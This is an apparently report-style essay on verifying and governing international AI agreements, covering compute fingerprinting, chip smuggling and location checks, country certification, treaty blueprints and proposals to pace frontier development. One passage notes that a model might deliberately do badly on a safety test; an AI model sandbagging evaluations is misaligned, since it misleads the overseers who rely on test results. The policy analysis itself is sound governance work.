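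### Confirming a fact without seeing the model

The most promising answer is to let computers do the inspecting. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could check the sample rule roughly as follows:

1. While a model trains, devices in the data centre compute short "fingerprints" of its code, its data and saved copies of the model. Nobody can reconstruct the originals from a fingerprint, but any change to the originals would produce a different one.
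2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, with dates, and nothing else.
3. The developer later sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built, examined and guarded together.
4. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training, and check the safety tests.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the developer followed the rule.

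Repeating a small part of the training can be enough to detect falsification. If a developer falsified 1% of the pieces, repeating 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece.

The system would still leave some risks. The neutral data centre would be an extremely attractive target for spies. Each side would need to know that the other's testing software was not secretly copying the model. A correct check could also confirm a misleading result, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test. And if the test is a poor measure of danger, verifying that a developer ran it does not improve safety.

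Harack and colleagues rated rules on computation in data centres as impossible to verify in 2025, but forecast that they would be verifiable after five years of serious effort if governments paid for the work. Nine months later, Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were still the least mature. He suggested a realistic standard for these devices: tampering should leave evidence, as breaking a seal does in a nuclear plant, even if it can't be prevented.

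### Four hard cases

**Open weights.** Inspectors can check a model before its developer publishes the parameters, but they cannot track the copies afterwards. Someone who retrains a downloaded model may stay far below the computation limit and still produce a dangerous system. At best, a treaty could require stricter tests before publication and oversee the large data centres that offer the model to the public, but neither measure would affect a copy on someone's own machines.

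**Efficiency.** As methods improve, a given ability takes less computation, so a smaller site is enough to break a rule. In two years, the site with 1,000 chips that needs more than three years today could reach the same ability in under five months if the computation required keeps halving every eight months. If it halves at the slower rate of every 13 months, the site would need between ten and eleven months.

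Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. Tracking new chips from the factory holds up better, because an inspector can follow each chip however few a violation requires. A stricter limit is harder to verify because fewer chips are enough to break it. The treaty proposals they reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in 12 days.

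Developers may also be able to spread a training run across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but Harack and colleagues thought it prudent to assume the method would eventually work for large ones.

**Military projects.** Governments are least willing to admit inspectors to military sites, where a breach would matter most. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more so after five years of effort. They want researchers to explore data centres built in movable containers. Inspectors would examine the containers and attach monitoring equipment before the armed forces took them to a secret location. States could also keep their AI data centres away from other secret equipment,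 so that inspecting the data centres does not expose that equipment.

**Smuggled chips.** On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not previously acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

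His testimony shows that a dominant seller, subject to strict American law, could not keep track of all its products, though it does not establish how many chips reached China. Inspectors who relied on sales records would start with the same gaps in their information.

Location checks could close some of these gaps. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. If a chip never answered, inspectors would not know where it was, but they would know to look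 for it.

A treaty would also change the incentives for Chinese companies with smuggled chips, which now have a strong incentive to hide them. If China joined, it would have to declare chips whose sale had broken American law, and it would probably do so only if the United States promised not to punish the owners. Such an amnesty would be unpopular in Congress, but without it the declarations would probably be incomplete from the start.

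### After inspectors find a problem

Most alarms would be false, even with good equipment. Suppose inspectors check 500 data centres every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly signalling a breach. They would get about 60 false alarms a year. If there were one real breach a year and they had a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 68 would be genuine.

An alarm should therefore lead to questions before penalties. The inspectors could ask privately for an explanation, then for access at short notice. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that a government could not avoid penalties by keeping inspectors out. If the evidence held up, the other members could publish it, stop sharing chips or models with the offender, restrict trade, and finally stop observing the limit themselves.

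Governments may not want to take those steps. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington has often avoided acting on other countries' breaches in order to protect an agreement, and has kept following it long after they stopped. Governments can also make the opposite mistake, as the United States did when it wrongly accused the Soviet Union over the size of its nuclear tests. Both mistakes would be less likely if an independent body established the facts and governments agreed on responses in advance, but the body could not force a government to act. If it referred serious breaches to the UN Security Council, as nuclear inspectors do, the United States or China could veto any action against itself.

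Some engineers would rather build the penalty into the hardware. A chip could require a digital licence that expires, and slow down or stop if nobody renews it. This penalty would take effect quickly, but it would give whoever controls the licences power over other countries' hospitals and banks as well as their AI companies. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger. Ansari judges that the technology needs research and that its political prospects are speculative.

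### Pressure from airlines and banks

Two existing aviation systems put pressure on states without an international police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether each country meets ICAO's standards and can bar airlines from the United States if their country fails. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in 2023.

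The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar for money laundering. It examines countries' laws and how well they work, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then treat business with a listed country as riskier, which makes it slower and more expensive. Pakistan passed a series of new laws while on the grey list, and came off it in 2022.

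The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering fell. Commercial aviation has become far safer since ICAO's founding in 1944, but better aircraft account for much of the improvement.

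### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would apply this approach to AI. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries and leave each government to supervise companies. To qualify, a country would need to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use, and show that it enforced its rules. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

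This arrangement eases the secrecy problem, because American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. It would also place little burden on small countries, since they could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. But the United States and China would probably not rely on each other's regulators without some of the technical checks described above.

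A country would also have to enforce the trade limits to keep its own certificate. This would reduce free riding on other countries' sanctions, because a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its market access.

Certifiers would have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries differ on when companies must report, to whom, and what happens if a test goes badly. FATF's experience suggests that certifiers should judge whether a country's system achieves certain results, rather than require identical laws. Import limits would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can recognise an aircraft but not a piece of software that an uncertified model helped to write.

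### If a large state refuses

Certification would work well against a small or medium-sized country that tried to attract frontier companies by offering to host them without limits. Those companies would need foreign chips and customers, and they would lose access to both.

Threatening trade restrictions would work much less well against China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a threat to withhold them would add little. China also has a huge domestic market, and its companies give away many of their best models, which anyone can download without importing them commercially. Loosening the chip controls in return for compliance, as Sebastian Mallaby suggests, would be a stronger incentive.

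A refusal by the United States would be harder still to overcome. If Europe and Japan banned products that relied on American AI, they would lose most of the leading models and much ordinary business software. The ban could easily hurt them more than it hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues recognise that if a major market left, others could leave too or weaken the rules.

FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not act on Ukraine's requests that year to blacklist Russia. Its lists have been most effective against countries that could not easily do without the international banking system.

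Trade pressure therefore cannot replace an agreement between the United States and China. If one country cheats, the other's main penalty is still to abandon its own restraint, so each would need to detect cheating early. If both accepted a limit enforced this way, they could use certification to keep companies from moving to places without a limit.

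## What would a process need in order to last?

To last for decades, an international process needs permanent staff, money that no single government can cut off, and a way to change technical limits faster than states can negotiate treaties. It also has to give countries reasons to stay after the leaders who joined have left office. All of this requires governments to spend money or give up some freedom of action, which helps explain why the existing AI forums have so little of it.

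### Staff, money and a calendar

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people who organise meetings and collect reports, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500, including inspectors. An AI process could start with a staff closer in size to the first, because keeping records and following up promises takes few people. Five permanent staff could have asked at the New Delhi summit which of the promises made at the Seoul summit governments and companies had kept.

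The UN bills its members on a scale that mainly reflects the size of their economies. The United States pays about 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%, so an AI secretariat that copied this scale would rely on two rivals for more than two fifths of its income. Capping any country's share at 10% would reduce the risk of relying on them, but the other countries would have to pay about 38% more. A reserve covering a year's costs would be cheaper protection. Donations from AI companies would be the easiest money to raise, but accepting them would do the most damage because the staff would be judging their own donors.

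A fixed calendar helps because people work to deadlines, as the rush of company safety policies just before the 2025 Paris summit showed. But a yearly meeting is too slow for an emergency. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting experts, without waiting for governments to vote, and the head of an AI secretariat could have similar power to call a meeting after a serious incident. Work between meetings also matters, and the Center on International Cooperation expects the months before the UN Dialogue's next session to determine whether broad attendance leads to any shared political understanding.

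*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a research group at Oxford, sets out options for giving the AI summits this kind of structure. It makes six recommendations about how the series should run.

| Question | Options | Recommendation | Taken up by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to meet | Yearly, with or without interim meetings; a looser schedule | Yearly summits, with ministers and technical experts meeting in between | Partly: summits have been roughly yearly, without a regular series of ministerial meetings |
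| Who runs it | The host; a small permanent team alongside the host; a full secretariat | The small permanent team | No |
| Who attends | The host's choice; fixed members; a core group plus guests; everyone | A core group for advanced AI and a wider one for public benefits | No: hosts still decide |
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation; bids; regional turns; joint hosts | Bids within a regional rotation, settled two years ahead | No formal system |
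| Who sets the agenda | The host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts; a steering committee | A plan for several years from the core group, with the host adding other topics | No: each host writes its own |
| Links to other bodies | – | Regular contact with the UN and the network of government AI institutes | Partly, through people who work in more than one forum |

The yearly schedule began before the memo, so it is little evidence that anyone followed the advice. The summits have also moved away from the memo's central recommendation to stay focused on the most capable AI.

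Velasco and colleagues saw that organisers might resist a permanent agenda. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to suit their own country, and a permanent agenda would limit that freedom. The memo therefore suggests adding structure gradually. That was sensible advice for early 2025, but two summits later the series has hardly begun to add any.

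### Members and votes

Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible members for the core group: the United States, China, the EU and five of its member states, and eight others. None is in Africa or Latin America. Switzerland, which will host the next summit, is not on the list, although under the memo's proposal only core members could host.

Any small group will have gaps like these. It matters more whether outsiders can join later. The Antarctic Treaty began with twelve countries in 1959, and other members can earn a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Twenty-nine countries now have a vote. The International Energy Agency (IEA), by contrast, admits only members of the OECD, so China cannot be a full member even though it uses more energy than any other country. An AI process should therefore define its core group by published criteria, such as having a frontier developer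 or making essential chips, and review the list every few years.

Voting rules can also vary with the decision. Any ten members might be enough to call an emergency meeting, while a binding limit would need much broader support. Suppose a process has 100 members, of which ten have frontier developers or make essential chips. If a limit needs a majority of those ten and a majority of the other 90, it must win at least six votes from the first group and 46 from the second. No single country could block the limit, and neither group could impose it on the other.

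But the United States or China could lose such a vote and leave. A binding limit would do little without both countries, so each will have something close to a veto over limits, whatever the voting rules are. The rules can still prevent either country from vetoing other decisions, such as publishing test results or investigating an incident.

### Changing limits without a new treaty

A common objection to early rules is that governments may make a bad guess permanent law. Past proposals for compute thresholds show this could easily happen. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set their lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The bottom of that range is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, so a treaty that had permanently set its threshold there would now cover student projects.

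The usual approach is to put aims and procedures in the treaty and numbers in an annex that members can change more easily. Shipping treaties show how much the amendment procedure matters. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of members had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments, but none took effect, mostly because ministries never completed the paperwork. Under the 1974 convention, a technical amendment instead takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of members, or from members whose combined fleets make up at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

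Even this would be slow for AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members agreed on new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect 19 months later. In that time, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall to about a fifth of its starting level if it halves every eight months, and to a little over a third if it halves every 13 months. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

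A technical committee could work at that speed if its changes took effect at once and members could overturn them afterwards. This would give unelected experts real power over a valuable industry, so the treaty should limit how far they can go. They might be free to move a threshold by up to a factor of ten, but not to turn a testing requirement into a ban. They would also need to be able to raise thresholds, because a rule that can only be tightened would confirm governments' fear of lock-in and discourage them from joining.

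### Keeping poorer states in

A poorer country that joins for a single payment has little reason to stay after receiving it. Continuing benefits work better, such as computing time at a shared centre or a yearly budget for training people to test models.

Some benefits should go to every country, including non-members. A warning about a software flaw takes almost no effort to share, and withholding it from a non-member would leave that country's hospitals open to attack. The process could share safety information with all countries and reserve computing time and money for members.

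Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that governments should promise to share AI's gains before they arrive, because early promises are easier to make and keep. One proposal they cite would have companies give away all profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output. No company's profits have come close to that level, so a company that made the promise today would owe nothing now and might never owe anything.

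A levy on large training runs would bring in money sooner. If runs cost $1 billion each, a 1% levy on twenty runs a year would raise $200 million annually, more than the ozone fund's first three-year budget. But the fund would receive more money when companies trained more large models, which the process is meant to limit. A fixed yearly contribution from richer members would avoid this conflict, though legislatures could cut it.

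### Five blueprints

Of the main proposals, the summit plan from Velasco and colleagues is the least demanding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for a Canadian think tank, want a framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as public safety, access to AI and military use. The safety protocol would divide AI into four tiers. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed.

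Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which government institutes could pause development after auditing the developer's models, security and management.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban some kinds of AI research and any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. People could keep using existing models.

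The last approach is to start with a few willing countries. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, had 16 members soon after its founding in 1989. It now has about 40, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

| Blueprint | Members | Legal form | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised summit series | About 16 in the core, others in a wider group | Political declarations | None; the calendar drives the work | Binds nobody |
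| Framework convention | A core group first, eventually every country | Treaty with protocols | Four tiers of risk | Protocols may come late or never |
| Conditional safety treaty | States working through their AI institutes | Treaty | A compute threshold, then audits | Needs frequent updates and institutes that rivals trust |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Treaty | Training computation and banned research | Political support does not exist yet, as MIRI accepts |
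| Growing coalition | A few willing countries, then others | Shared standards, perhaps a treaty later | Failure to meet the standards | Little effect on frontier AI until the two leaders join |

Some of these blueprints could be combined. A coalition could agree on tests that a later treaty adopts, and a framework convention could include a conditional treaty as its first protocol. The second combination would also reduce the wait for binding rules, a known problem with framework conventions. States signed the climate convention in 1992, but the first binding limits under it, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the first protocols together with the convention.

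MIRI's draft is harder to combine with the others because it rests on a different view of the danger, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If that view is right, a treaty that allows development after a good audit is too weak, but if it is wrong, adopting MIRI's draft would sacrifice a great deal of medical and scientific progress for nothing. Governments are unlikely to settle this disagreement before they negotiate, so the first agreement will probably have to let the rules be tightened or loosened later.

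The joint laboratory raises a different objection, that it would concentrate too much power in one place. Supporters can reply that a small number of people in a few companies already make these decisions, and that a shared laboratory would end the race to build the most advanced AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also divide authority among a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a body that settles disputes. But whoever gained control of the laboratory would control the strongest AI in the world, with no rival able to resist, and thieves would need to break into only one place to steal it.

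A global body that can stop certain training runs is much less dangerous than one that owns the best model. It could still abuse its power, for instance if a majority used safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor. Narrow grounds for stopping a run, a right of appeal, and orders that lapse after 90 days unless members renew them would all reduce that risk. It seems countries could get most of the benefit of international control without a joint laboratory, so the case for building one is weak at present.

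### Treaties take years and models take months

OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months. The table is based on the more cautious assumption that a leading company releases a new frontier model every three months.

| Treaty | First talks | In force | Time taken | New models from one company in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | About 2 years | 8 |
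| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965, when the US presented a draft | March 1970 | About 4½ years | 18 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980, when a working group began | April 1997 | About 17 years | 68 |

The gap is so wide that two caveats don't change the conclusion. First, the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Montreal Protocol took seven years if we count from January 1982, when talks began on the convention that preceded it. Second, not every new model is a large advance.

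AI progress may also be speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Treaties can be quick when the subject is narrow and the need is obvious. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took five months to agree a convention on notifying each other of such accidents, and it entered into force a month later. It needed only three countries to take effect. A similar convention on AI incidents could extend the planned channel between the United States and China to every country.

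States can also apply a treaty before it is legally in force. Twenty-three countries agreed on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947. They began applying it provisionally the next year, and it governed much of world trade that way until 1995. The US government joined without a Senate vote. But provisional application is easy to end, and governments usually cannot use it to override their own laws.

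### Slowing down while governments negotiate

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow the models. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures. Its signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

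Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The request is still useful, because nobody can pace AI development without ways to measure it and check what others are doing, and these take years to build. In June, Amodei had similarly described earlier policies, such as transparency laws, as ways to keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction, but he added that they were not enough.

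In September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

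The second step needs governments because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Its signatories offered this as a response to the speed of events, not as a replacement for law. Without legal protection, though, a company's lawyers might advise it not to join.

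In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

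Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

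Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models follow once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be smaller, because staff and older models can keep working during each wait.

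A 14-day wait is mainly a trial of the method, as Anthropic says, and would not give governments much time to negotiate. Longer waits could matter a great deal, and they have an advantage as an international rule because two governments that disagree about a model's risk can still agree on a date. Governments would still have to define which models "advance the frontier" and what counts as using one for research, and evaluators would need to see the company's internal records. China would also have to accept such evaluators in its own companies.

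Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Häggström wants AI development to stop. Both could see a waiting period as better than no limit, though it would not settle their disagreement.

### A role for companies without a veto

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that AI needs no rules, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

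The charge deserves an answer because rules with fixed costs favour large companies. If approval costs $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Leading companies may also like a limit that stops others from catching up. In June, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, and both would expect to advise it.

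But Amodei's plan would also slow Anthropic, and it would not shield companies from lawsuits. A useful test for regulatory capture is whether a company would still support a rule that applied only to the few largest developers. A high compute threshold can roughly limit a rule to those developers, at least until cheaper methods let smaller companies build models with dangerous abilities.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Under liability, courts would make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators would not have to judge models in advance. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Liability gives companies a good reason to be careful about ordinary harms. It works less well for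 a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), though he often criticises Anthropic.

Existing organisations and treaties offer several models for the companies' role. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four voting delegates: two from government, one from employers and one from workers. Companies can join technical study groups at the International Telecommunication Union, but only states vote on its treaties. The tobacco treaty, by contrast, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

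The telecommunications model suits AI best. The companies know too much for governments to exclude them, but a company should not vote on its own limits. Velasco and colleagues similarly suggest that leading companies could attend as observers. Their experts could propose tests and point out mistakes. Their submissions would be published, and people the companies do not pay would make the final decision. Smaller developers, open-source groups and independent scientists would also need seats, and perhaps money to attend, or the largest companies would supply most of the advice.

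### When a new government wants to leave

An agreement signed in 2027 would face a new American president in January 2029, who might withdraw from it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Nearly every other country stayed, and the process survived. A limit on frontier AI would be less likely to survive a US withdrawal, because China would then have little reason to keep it.

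A treaty can't force a determined government to stay, but it can slow its exit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. A year's notice would give other countries time to respond or persuade the government to change its mind, and if new models arrive every three months, it would cover four of them. But longer notice also makes joining less attractive, especially to a legislature that already distrusts international bodies.

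Keeping the parts of the process legally separate would help it last. A US president who rejected a limit on training could then leave the protocol that set it without closing the incident channel or withdrawing American scientists from joint tests. A later president could also rejoin more easily if the meetings, records and staff were still there.

National law gives stronger protection, because a president can often withdraw from an international agreement without Congress but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress and a few large states required outside testing of frontier models, American companies would have to continue it even if a president withdrew from the treaty.
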